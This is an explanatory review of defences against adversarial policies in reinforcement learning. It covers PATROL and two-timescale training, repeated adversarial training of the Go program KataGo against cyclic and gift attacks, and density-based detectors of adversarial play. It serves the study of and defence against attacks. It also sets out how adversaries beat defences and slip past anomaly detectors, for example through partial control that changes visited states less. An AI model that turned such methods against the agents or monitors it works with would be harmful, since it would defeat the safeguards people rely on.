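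The guaranteed score may still be low. Guo and colleagues say it varies by game and that they can't promise any particular win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, one of the two policies that PATROL produced won only 24% of its games against the other. If the pair were an exact equilibrium, 24% would be the highest win rate that side could guarantee.

### How PATROL searches for the equilibrium

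PATROL trains K policies for each side, in pairs:

1. For each policy, find the strongest opponent among the K policies on the other side, meaning the one that holds it to the lowest score.
2. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO for a set number of iterations.
3. Update a separate network that estimates each pair's long-term reward, and return to the first step.
4. When training ends, play all the policies on one side against all those on the other and release the strongest policy for each side.

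For a pair (v, a), call v's strongest opponent in the pool a′, and a's strongest opponent v′. The algorithm tries to shrink this gap:

V(v′, a) − V(v, a′)

Training v against a′ raises the term on the right, and training a against v′ lowers the term on the left. If a′ and v′ are true best responses, the gap is zero only at an equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues infer that the gap keeps shrinking as training goes on. But their inequality compares the updated policies with the same two opponents as before. In the next iteration the algorithm chooses the strongest opponents anew, and the gap can widen if a different one is now stronger.

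### Does the theorem cover every adversary?

Guo and colleagues state a theorem that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as the number of training games increases. The theorem assumes a suitably small learning rate and a smooth reward function. For several reasons, it does not apply to the trained policies. If it did, it would settle whether they are safe against unseen attacks, up to that error.

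The proof assumes that K is large enough for the pool to include the strongest possible opponent, but K is 2 in the main experiments. A gap of zero within such a small pool is not evidence of an equilibrium. For example, if each side in rock-paper-scissors had two policies that always played rock, the gap would be zero because every game would be a tie, even though an outside policy that always played paper would win every game. PATROL wouldn't stay in that state, because training against rock would push its policies towards paper.

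To show that each policy gets closer to the equilibrium, another step in the proof uses the slope of the reward at the current policy to bound the reward at the equilibrium policy. This works if the reward function is concave, like a landscape with a single hill. In a landscape with several hills, the slope at one point doesn't limit the height of a distant hill. Guo and colleagues claim that the theorem holds without concavity, but the preceding step establishes the bound only between one policy and the next in training.

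In one of Guo and colleagues' test problems, one player chooses x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³ and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. They give the equilibrium as x = 6, y = 0, where the value is −108, and report that PATROL finds it. But if y stays at 0, the first player can move to x = −50 and get −147,500. So the point PATROL found withstands small changes by either player, but not a large change by the first. Adversarial policies exploit the same weakness in victims trained by self-play.

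Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that even a local equilibrium is computationally hard to find when the reward function can have any shape. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which guarantees convergence but not within any set time. But it makes a short training run with two policies per side unlikely to reach a global equilibrium. Guo and colleagues also say that their guarantee does not extend to turn-based games such as Go.

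PATROL is therefore better understood as a promising training method than as a proof of safety.

### PATROL under attack

Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with self-play in the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, running each method four times. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting victims, using both the founding paper's attack and Wu and colleagues' stronger attack, which tries to change the victim's actions. Both attacks generally succeeded less often against PATROL's victims than against those trained by self-play. The difference was hard to see in Sumo Ants, where these attacks rarely work.

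In every game, the adversaries' average win rate also stayed below that of the victim's own training partner. The partners' win rates therefore give upper limits for both attacks:

| Game | Attacks on player 1 won less than | Attacks on player 2 won less than |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 76% | 24% |
| Kick and Defend | 41% | 56% |
| Sumo Ants | 30% | 50% |
| Pong | 49% | 51% |
| StarCraft II | 48% | 52% |

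The table leaves out Sumo Humans because the two PATROL policies' published win rates against each other, 49% and 72%, add up to more than 100%.

Against victims trained by self-play, the founding paper's attack did win more often than their training partners did. Guo and colleagues conclude that PATROL's victims have a guaranteed minimum performance against these attacks. However, an attacker could use the training partner's own policy, so a best response must do at least as well as the partner. An adversary that does worse has not found the best response, so some of PATROL's apparent robustness reflects an incomplete search. A tougher test would start the adversary from a copy of the partner's weights and see whether it could improve. The researchers also used the same attack settings for every victim, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by tuning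 the settings for PATROL.

The adversaries' behaviour is more encouraging. In videos of the robot games, adversaries trained against self-play victims still behaved strangely, but those trained against PATROL's victims no longer did. PATROL's victims also ignored the strange behaviour that had worked on the self-play victims. Perhaps PATROL fixes the easily exploited weaknesses and forces attackers to play closer to the real game.

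PATROL did not make the victims worse in normal play. In Kick and Defend, a ready-made normal opponent won 12% of games against one of PATROL's players and 52% against the equivalent player trained by self-play. For the other player, the figures were 30% and 50%. In You Shall Not Pass, training took 41.5 hours, compared with 24 hours for self-play. PATROL therefore needs far less computation than training 80 opponents.

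It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from having several policies. Against the same self-play opponent in You Shall Not Pass, the self-play player won 18% of games, while PATROL's player 1 won 33% with K = 1, 42% with K = 2 and 44% with K = 3. More than half of the improvement was therefore present with K = 1, where there is no choice of opponent. Guo and colleagues measured this in ordinary games, and the effect of K on robustness to new adversaries could differ.

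### A fast adversary and a slow victim

Liu and colleagues use only one adversary at a time and change how fast each player learns. Repeated fine-tuning goes in circles partly because the victim adapts completely to the latest adversary. If the victim changes only slightly at a time, the adversary can find the next weakness before the victim has adapted too far.

The earlier victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its exploitability is 0.25, and the best response is paper. Full retraining against paper would make it play only scissors and raise its exploitability to 1. If it instead moves ten percentage points from rock to scissors, its exploitability falls to 0.10. The best response is then rock, so the victim should shift towards paper. Another ten-point move, from scissors to paper, would overshoot and raise exploitability to 0.15, so the steps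 have to be small.

The basic version of the method trains the adversary to a full best response, lets the victim take one small step against it, and repeats. This would be very slow in a large game. In the practical version, called two-timescale training, both players learn continuously, but the adversary takes much larger steps so it always stays close to a best response. Volodin trained the two players in alternating bursts, without this asymmetry.

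The method also allows for an attacker with only partial control of the other agent, as when somebody hijacks a machine that partly resists. At each time step, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

(1 − ε) · normal policy + ε · adversarial policy

When ε is 1, this is the ordinary attack. Liu and colleagues prove that the attack can change the victim's total discounted reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor. This bound is very loose in long games. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε, but the total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useful only when the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

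Partial control can also make an attack harder to catch with a detector that relies on unusual observations. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, an adversary with ε = 0.2 won as often as one with full control but caused a much smaller change in the states the game passed through.

#### What the convergence result assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest achievable value. The number of steps needed grows polynomially with 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the effective length of the game. In the practical version, the adversary's learning rate is proportional to δ⁴ and the victim's to δ⁸. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.1 would make the adversary's learning rate 10,000 times the victim's.

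Unlike PATROL's proof, this one doesn't depend on a pool that happens to contain the strongest opponent. It covers every adversary with the given degree of control, including full control, but only under restrictive conditions:

- The policy must be a table with a separate probability for each action in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so changing the response to one state also changes the response to others.
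- The game's starting positions must give enough coverage of the states that matter later. Otherwise, the number of steps required may have no useful limit.
- The guarantee applies to the average over training, and the algorithm releases a victim drawn at random from the run. The last victim could be worse than average, although Liu and colleagues say that an extra term in the objective would extend the result to it.

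The theorem doesn't apply to a simulated robot, because the robot has continuous joint positions and its policy is a neural network. It does apply to games with a manageable number of states, which are also the games where other methods can compute an equilibrium.

#### Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

Kuhn poker is a three-card version of poker, small enough for a computer to find the exact best response by searching the whole game tree. The results therefore don't depend on how well an attacker was trained. Training with a full best response reached the lowest exploitability, and did so fastest and with the least variation. Two-timescale training came close when the adversary learned sufficiently faster than the victim, but training both at equal speeds did worse.

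In RoboSumo, where an exact calculation is impossible, training at equal speeds made the victim's score swing up and down, while two-timescale training made it settle quickly. The researchers then trained new adversaries with PPO against the trained victims, with ε set to 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The adversaries scored lowest against victims from two-timescale training, in a comparison that also included self-play, training at equal speeds, and fictitious play, in which an agent trains against the average of its opponent's past policies.

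This is a proper test with newly trained adversaries, but it covers only one family of robot games and one attack algorithm. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with PATROL or population-based training, and the papers on those two methods use self-play as their main baseline, so there is no good basis for ranking the three methods.

### PATROL against a neutral bystander

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested PATROL in a setting it wasn't designed for. The victim fights a computer-controlled army in StarCraft II while the adversary controls neutral units nearby. These units take no direct part in the fight, but they can affect what the victim observes and does. On the simplest map, each side has one soldier. The victim's win rates there were:

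| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% |
| CAMP, a defence against altered inputs | 100% | 6% |
| PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after the attacker retrained and changed the density of adversaries | 98% | 38% |

PATROL's 82% is a large improvement, with almost no loss of performance in normal play. But it comes from a contest between one victim and one adversary, and the defender knew about the attacker's agent beforehand, although PATROL was supposed to work without such knowledge.

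The study interprets the drop to 38% as a defence failing once the attacker adapts, but the attacker changed both its training and the density of adversaries. The new training may have exposed a new weakness, or the different density may have made the game harder. Separating these explanations would take another run with the original density. The study also describes PATROL as based on a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy before the other responds. Guo and colleagues based it on Nash equilibrium and left the Stackelberg version for future work, so the defence in this test may differ from the original.

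The same study retrained victims against three fixed adversaries, without PATROL. Their win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. Single training caused the same kind of forgetting in the founding experiment. The drop without an attack was much smaller under PATROL, but this may be partly because PATROL was tested on the one-soldier map, which is an easier task. The study's text and the caption of its results table give different maps for the experiment without PATROL, and neither is the one-soldier map.

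## Adversarial training tested on superhuman Go programs

The robots in the original experiment were not especially good at their games, so stronger agents might be hard to exploit even without a special defence. Go offers a way to test this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

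*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) considers Go a favourable setting for building a robust agent. The best programs play far better than any human. An adversary can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, which gives it far fewer options than a robot with two dozen joint positions to control. Playing well and being robust also don't inherently conflict, since a Go player at equilibrium would be both extremely strong and impossible to exploit. A defence that fails in Go is therefore unlikely to do better in less favourable settings.

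### KataGo and the first two attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. Its neural network takes a board position, gives a probability for each possible next move, and estimates who will win. KataGo then searches ahead in steps called visits, each of which usually adds a new position to a tree of possible continuations. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human. In self-play training, KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to predict each game's winner and the moves that the search preferred.

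The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The adversary had its own network and search, normally with 600 visits per move, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so training began against weak early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

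The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, so the adversary also passed and won on points under the scoring rules used. Wang and colleagues responded with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in normal play, where the protected version won 46% of games against the unprotected one.

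They then repeated the attack against the protected program, and the new adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. In what they call the cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the group inside the ring first, as an amateur would. But its network badly misjudges these positions, typically estimating KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

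More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unprotected program at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The passing rule failed against a newly trained adversary, as fine-tuning did for the runner, although the rule wasn't adversarial training. The rule hadn't created the weakness, because the cyclic attack also beat KataGo with the rule switched off, in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. But it did increase the computation needed to train an adversary, from about 20 GPU-days for the first to 2,223 for the second. A GPU-day is one day of computation on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Some of the difference arose because the second adversary also had to beat KataGo with search.

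### Starting self-play games in the middle of an attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added a mild form of adversarial training to the program's main training run. Tseng and colleagues call it positional adversarial training:

1. The developer writes down board positions in which a cyclic attack is under way.
2. The software starts a small share of self-play games from these positions.
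3. KataGo plays both sides to the end, searching before each move.
4. The network learns from these games in the same way as from any others.

KataGo never plays against the adversary itself. Each seeded game starts in the kind of position that the network misjudges, so a few games can help a lot, but someone must understand the attack well enough to write the positions down. The seeded share began at 0.08% of games and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other ring shapes that fooled the program.

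The original cyclic adversary soon stopped working, winning none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also found signs of the change inside the network. They compared KataGo's activations on a ring position with those on a copy that differed by one stone, which broke the ring. A few groups of values in one layer differed strongly between the two positions, and adversarial training had changed the same groups in a similar way.

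They then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Each gain in win rate took more computation than in the original attack, so they thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might eventually require an impractical amount of computation.

Tseng and colleagues tested that idea on networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received roughly three and five times as much adversarial training. For the December network, they trained a new adversary from an early copy of the original one, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train the victim.

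In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but Go's superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. Giving away the stones wouldn't have helped even without the rule.

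Training on ring-shaped groups could hardly have prepared KataGo for the gift attack. That training didn't cause the weakness, since KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge positions from the attack. The attack's win rate falls sharply when the victim searches with more than 1,024 visits.

A cyclic adversary that had been trained further also beat the December network, winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of its roughly 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search the network needs to be superhuman.

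The following table compares cyclic adversaries with KataGo at 4,096 visits. Each adversary's training includes that of the earlier adversary from which it started.

| KataGo network | Time under adversarial training | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Share of the network's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
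| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues gave the first share as 14%, because they had a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

Attacking the latest network took about two-thirds more computation than attacking the unprotected one, and the resulting adversary won less often. But the computation used to train KataGo had grown even faster, so the attack required a slightly smaller fraction of the victim's training computation. The networks also changed in size and design over these two years, so the table can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

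The win rates in the last three rows rise even though each network had more practice than the last. At least part of the rise is due to better attacks. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the one trained against the December network itself won 27%. So the December network had been weaker than the first test suggested. The more successful adversary also needed less extra training, 293 GPU-days compared with 1,098. Those 293 GPU-days are less than 1% of the compute used to train the May network, although the attacker needed the earlier adversary as a starting point.

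An attacker doesn't always need a trained adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the games with the larger ring and then played the December 2023 network without help from a computer. He beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeded positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found, and KataGo's developer used them sparingly to preserve its normal play. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a more aggressive defence, which repeats fine-tuning for nine rounds. It started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary:

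1. Freeze the latest adversary and continue the victim's training, with 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Stop when the victim's win rate against the adversary levels off, then freeze the victim.
3. Continue the adversary's training against the new victim, starting with few visits and gradually increasing them.
4. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or runs out of its computing budget, then start the next round.

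The 18% share of games against the adversary is a compromise. The victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so self-play supplied about 90% of the new data. In trial runs, reducing self-play's share of the data to 80% or less often made the victim much weaker in normal play, while raising it to 95% or more slowed the victim's progress against the adversary.

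| Round | Victim's training, GPU-days | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Most visits the victim used while the adversary trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely won every game, which is odd for a superhuman program playing an opponent that loses to amateurs. The victim also remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

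Each victim could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could generally beat all the earlier victims, so the process did not cycle as repeated fine-tuning does in rock-paper-scissors. The victims probably kept their defences against old attacks because their training data still included games from every previous round. The researchers hadn't planned this, but it gives a single network some of the benefit of training against a population.

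But after nine rounds, the ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, using a cyclic attack. Over the rounds, the adversaries had changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and the last one used a small diamond. A human would see these as the same trick and answer them the same way. The victims seem to have learned each version more or less separately, instead of learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

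Tseng and colleagues put the ninth adversary's total training compute at 26% of the victim's. This figure needs some care because both totals include the compute used to train the adversaries from the first eight rounds. The ninth adversary also started from what its predecessors had learned, an advantage an outsider would not have.

#### Adversaries that start from outside

For a more realistic test, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final victim, starting from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack. It never played the victims from the earlier rounds. With just under 5% of the victim's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

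This adversary also found a cyclic attack, though an elaborate one. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while it surrounds the ring. Then it threatens to cut the ring at a point where the victim's stones are almost joined. The victim connects them and fills its own last empty point, so the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

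At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games. A second outside adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, had similar results, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% against unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, so nine rounds of training did make it harder to find an attack that works against a victim with a lot of search. The defence helped little at low visits. The outside adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unprotected program.

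The 4% understates the victim's risk. The ninth adversary won 59% of games at the same number of visits, so there was a successful attack that the two outside adversaries had failed to find. More training might or might not have helped them. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked at high visits, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier results.

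#### Victims that only looked robust

Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the victims they had trained against once those victims used 16 visits or more. With only these tests, three of the nine victims would have appeared fairly secure. But the ninth adversary beat every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked at all. As the table shows, these adversaries trained only against victims with 32 visits or fewer, and two of the runs were fairly short. Good attacks on these victims may also take longer to find, which would help a defender somewhat. However, a developer who had stopped after round eight would have released a victim that seemed secure but was still vulnerable.

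### Is the network design to blame?

The cyclic attack works against several Go programs besides KataGo, so the cause is probably something they share. KataGo's developer suggested that the cause is the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails when the group forms a large ring.

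Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. It beat Go professionals in two of three games, and they estimate that it becomes superhuman at 65,536 visits. A newly trained cyclic adversary won 78% of games against it at that setting. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

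A position on an 11-by-11 board, which shouldn't demand much long-distance reasoning, shows how specific the error is. Black is winning, but the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 80% with 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was correct.

The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, although a deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because both sides evaluate groups the same way and can share a blind spot about rings.

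Combining convolutional and transformer layers gives slightly more hope. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two types of layer and trained the network on human games. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the probability of a successful cyclic attack was 24% against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But these games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and one trained against the mixed network could do much better, as every fresh attack on KataGo did.

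### Cheap repairs and expensive attacks

Stopping a known attack in Go took little compute. Training the victims over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, about 1% of the compute used to train the original network. The final victim was somewhat weaker than the original network in normal play, winning 34% of games against it at 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman. This defence therefore gave up a little strength for robustness, although the two don't conflict in principle.

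Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the victims. This limited the number and quality of the training rounds, since the researchers stopped training some adversaries early to save computation. They admit that it isn't clear whether a victim learns anything useful from a weak adversary.

They therefore recommend looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations directly, without first finding a real game that would produce them. If finding an attack took about as much compute as repairing the victim, the same compute would allow many more rounds. Whether that would be enough depends on how the victim generalises. It may need an enormous number of examples if it learns each ring shape separately, but perhaps only a few if it learns the general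 idea. After nine rounds, the victim showed little sign of having learned the general idea, and a victim trained on seeded positions could still be beaten with a bigger ring.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest the policy-space methods described earlier, which might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove it. Another proposal is to let the victim keep updating while an attacker is learning to beat it. The attacker would then have no fixed target, but the developer would lose the benefit of validating a frozen model. That may be acceptable for a Go program but less so for a self-driving car.

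The latest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024. In the same month, the project began to release a larger and stronger series, which Tseng and colleagues left out because it would have required reworking their attack software. KataGo's public update log lists further strong networks in March and April 2026. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the project has also released networks based on transformers. A search in October 2026 found no published test of a newly trained adversary against any of these networks. The project's own strength ratings don't measure resistance to adversaries, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and the June 2022 network also did very well in such games.

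## How a density model of normal play detects an adversary

Building a density-based detector doesn't require finding attacks, which took most of the effort in adversarial training in Go. Testing whether the detector works still requires attacks, and there is much less evidence from such tests than there is for adversarial training.

### Building the detector

The defender builds and runs the detector in five steps:

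1. Record the victim playing many games against normal opponents, and set some of those games aside.
2. Choose what to model at each time step: the victim's observation, its activations, or the whole transition from one state to the next.
3. Fit a density model to the games that were not set aside.
4. Score every step of the held-out games, and choose a threshold that only a small share of these normal steps fall below.
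5. Score each new step during real play, and raise an alarm when the score is below the threshold.

The most obvious choice is to model observations, since they include the opponent's position. Liu and colleagues point out that the original adversary's behaviour is odd enough to spot easily even in still images. Another option is to model the victim network's activations, which depend on how the network processes an observation. If the network ignores some detail, an odd value there barely changes the activations, so the detector won't flag it. The risk is that two very different observations can produce similar activations. A model of whole transitions can also detect an unusual change between states that are each ordinary.

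A common density model is the Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters, called components. Each component is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the model adds the curves together:

p(x) = w₁ · N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K · N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here x is the list of values recorded at one step, K is the number of components, and N is the Gaussian (bell-curve) density. Component k has centre μ_k and accounts for a share w_k of the data. Its covariance matrix Σ_k gives the spread of each value and how the values vary together.

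Suppose a single activation is near 0 in the 70% of steps when the opponent is far away, and near 6 in the 30% when the opponent is close. If both clusters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the activation's density is p(x) = 0.7 · N(x; 0, 1) + 0.3 · N(x; 6, 1). Detectors usually use the natural logarithm of the density, called the log-likelihood, because densities over many values become extremely small.

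| Activation | Density | Log-likelihood | Threshold −4.9 (flags 1% of normal steps) | Threshold −6.4 (flags 0.1% of normal steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | −1.3 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 6 | 0.120 | −2.1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 3 | 0.0044 | −5.4 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 10 | 0.00004 | −10.1 | Alarm | Alarm |

One bell curve isn't enough to model this data. The average activation is 1.8, so a single fitted curve would give 3 a higher density than 6, although the victim's activation is hardly ever near 3. The last two columns show that reducing false alarms can also make the detector miss an adversary. One that held the activation near 3 would set off the alarm at the 1% setting but not at the 0.1% setting.

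A real defender doesn't know the true distribution and has to estimate the threshold from held-out games. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the threshold is about the 100th-lowest score among 10,000 held-out steps. A model usually gives higher likelihoods to the data it was fitted to, so a threshold taken from those data would be too high and would flag too much new normal play. The defender should also hold out whole games instead of scattered steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

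### What the founding analysis measured

Gleave and colleagues modelled the activations of the victim's two feed-forward layers, joining the 64 values from each into a list of 128 for every step. In each game, they recorded 20,000 steps of one victim playing against each opponent. They fitted the mixture to steps against a single normal opponent and used other steps against the same opponent for validation.

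They tried mixtures of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 components and compared them by held-out likelihood and by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of parameters) · ln(number of steps) − 2 · (total log-likelihood)

A lower value is better, and a larger model has to fit the data much better to justify its extra parameters. With a full covariance matrix, each component has 8,384 parameters, so 20 components have about 168,000. With 20,000 steps of data, doubling the number of components to 40 would have to raise the average log-likelihood by about 42 per step to offset the added parameters. Twenty components with full covariance ranked first on both measures for most victims and second for the rest.

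The adversary produced the least likely activations, and an opponent that moved at random produced only slightly more likely ones. Two other normal opponents, which the model had not been fitted to, produced activations almost as likely as the validation data in every game except Sumo Humans, where their activations were as unlikely as those from random play.

The Sumo Humans result suggests that a detector would struggle in this game. A likelihood threshold high enough to flag the random opponent would also have flagged ordinary wrestlers. A lower threshold might separate these wrestlers from the adversary, but the adversary's likelihood was only slightly below theirs. One remedy is to record the victim against many normal opponents, since a model with 168,000 parameters can learn one opponent's habits in great detail. But a model broad enough to cover every normal wrestler may also assign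 a higher likelihood to the adversary, which in this game kneels in a stable position rather than thrashing on the floor.

The random opponent hardly ever won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass, yet the activations it produced were nearly as unlikely as those the adversary produced. A low likelihood therefore shows that play is unusual, but not that the victim is about to lose.

Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping similar points together where possible. The adversary's points were clearly separate from those of normal opponents and more widely scattered than those of the random opponent. This fits the mixture results, but the scatter is weaker evidence because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

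Gleave and colleagues only wanted to explain the attack, so they set no threshold, reported no detection rate and did not train an adversary to evade the model. They compared average likelihoods over thousands of steps, and averages can differ clearly even when the likelihoods of most individual steps overlap. Their results are therefore not enough to tell how well an alarm would have worked.

### Densities over whole transitions

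Researchers have since built working detectors for reinforcement learning, but mostly to catch problems other than adversarial policies. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (2022), Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues modelled the whole transition (state, action, next state and reward). Their attacker tampers with the state the agent receives. A false state may look ordinary on its own but be an implausible result of the previous state and action.

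They trained agents on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and driving a taxi round a grid, and recorded 500 games with each, making the agent take a random action about 10% of the time. Without the random actions, one missed attack could knock the agent off its usual path, and every later step would look like an attack.

Villanueva and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest density of any recorded normal transition. This requires no examples of attacks, but a single outlier can determine the threshold, and recording more games can only lower it. They also took the threshold from the data they had fitted the model to, which makes false alarms on new games more likely.

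The researchers compared eight detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacked transitions flagged and the share of normal transitions left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The Gaussian mixture scored 0.99 or 1.00 against all three attacks in all four tasks when it used the better of two ways of scaling the data. With the other scaling, it scored only 0.52 to 0.72 on the pole-balancing task. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded transition, often scored close to 0.5.

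These scores overstate the detectors' performance for two reasons. First, the tests restored the true state after every correct detection, so errors could not build up. Second, the researchers tried several settings for each detector and reported the best ones, so the attacks influenced the choice of model even though the thresholds came from normal data alone.

The attacks added random noise to the state or, in the taxi task, a shift of one square. They differed mainly in timing. They involved no opponent, and they falsified the state, which an adversarial policy never does.

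*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes an earlier detector with the same problem. A network predicts the current video frame from the previous frames and actions. The detector then compares the actions the policy would choose on the predicted frame and on the frame it received, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a preset amount. This check makes sense for doctored frames, but an adversary lying still on the floor is easy to predict, at least for a network that predicts well on unfamiliar scenes. The two frames would then match, and the detector would raise no alarm even if the runner fell over.

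A density over the whole transition, like Villanueva and colleagues', has a better chance of detecting the adversary here, because it can give a transition a low score when its starting position is rare, even if what follows is entirely predictable.

### Mahalanobis distance on the victim's features

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the next-to-last layer of networks that play Atari games. They grouped the recorded steps by the action the policy chose and fitted one bell curve to each group. The score of a new state s is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

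M(s) = the smallest value, over all actions c, of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

Here f(s) is the list of features in that layer, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the group for action c. With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many features, the covariance matrix stops the score from counting correlated features twice. A high score means an unusual state, so the alarm goes off above the threshold instead of below it.

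If the features in each group follow a bell curve, the squared distance to the correct group follows a known chi-squared distribution, and the defender can look up the threshold in a table. For 50 features and a 5% false-alarm rate per step, the threshold is 67.5. The smallest distance doesn't have quite the same distribution, although Zhang and colleagues state that it does, because the nearest group may be closer than the correct one. This error would only reduce false alarms.

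The bell-curve assumption is a bigger concern. In tests on the racing game Enduro, half the states were normal and half abnormal, and an outlier-resistant version of the detector scored the same 95.9% accuracy in five of six tests. The most likely explanation is that it caught every abnormal state but flagged about 8% of the normal ones instead of the intended 5%. A threshold set using held-out games would have avoided the extra false alarms.

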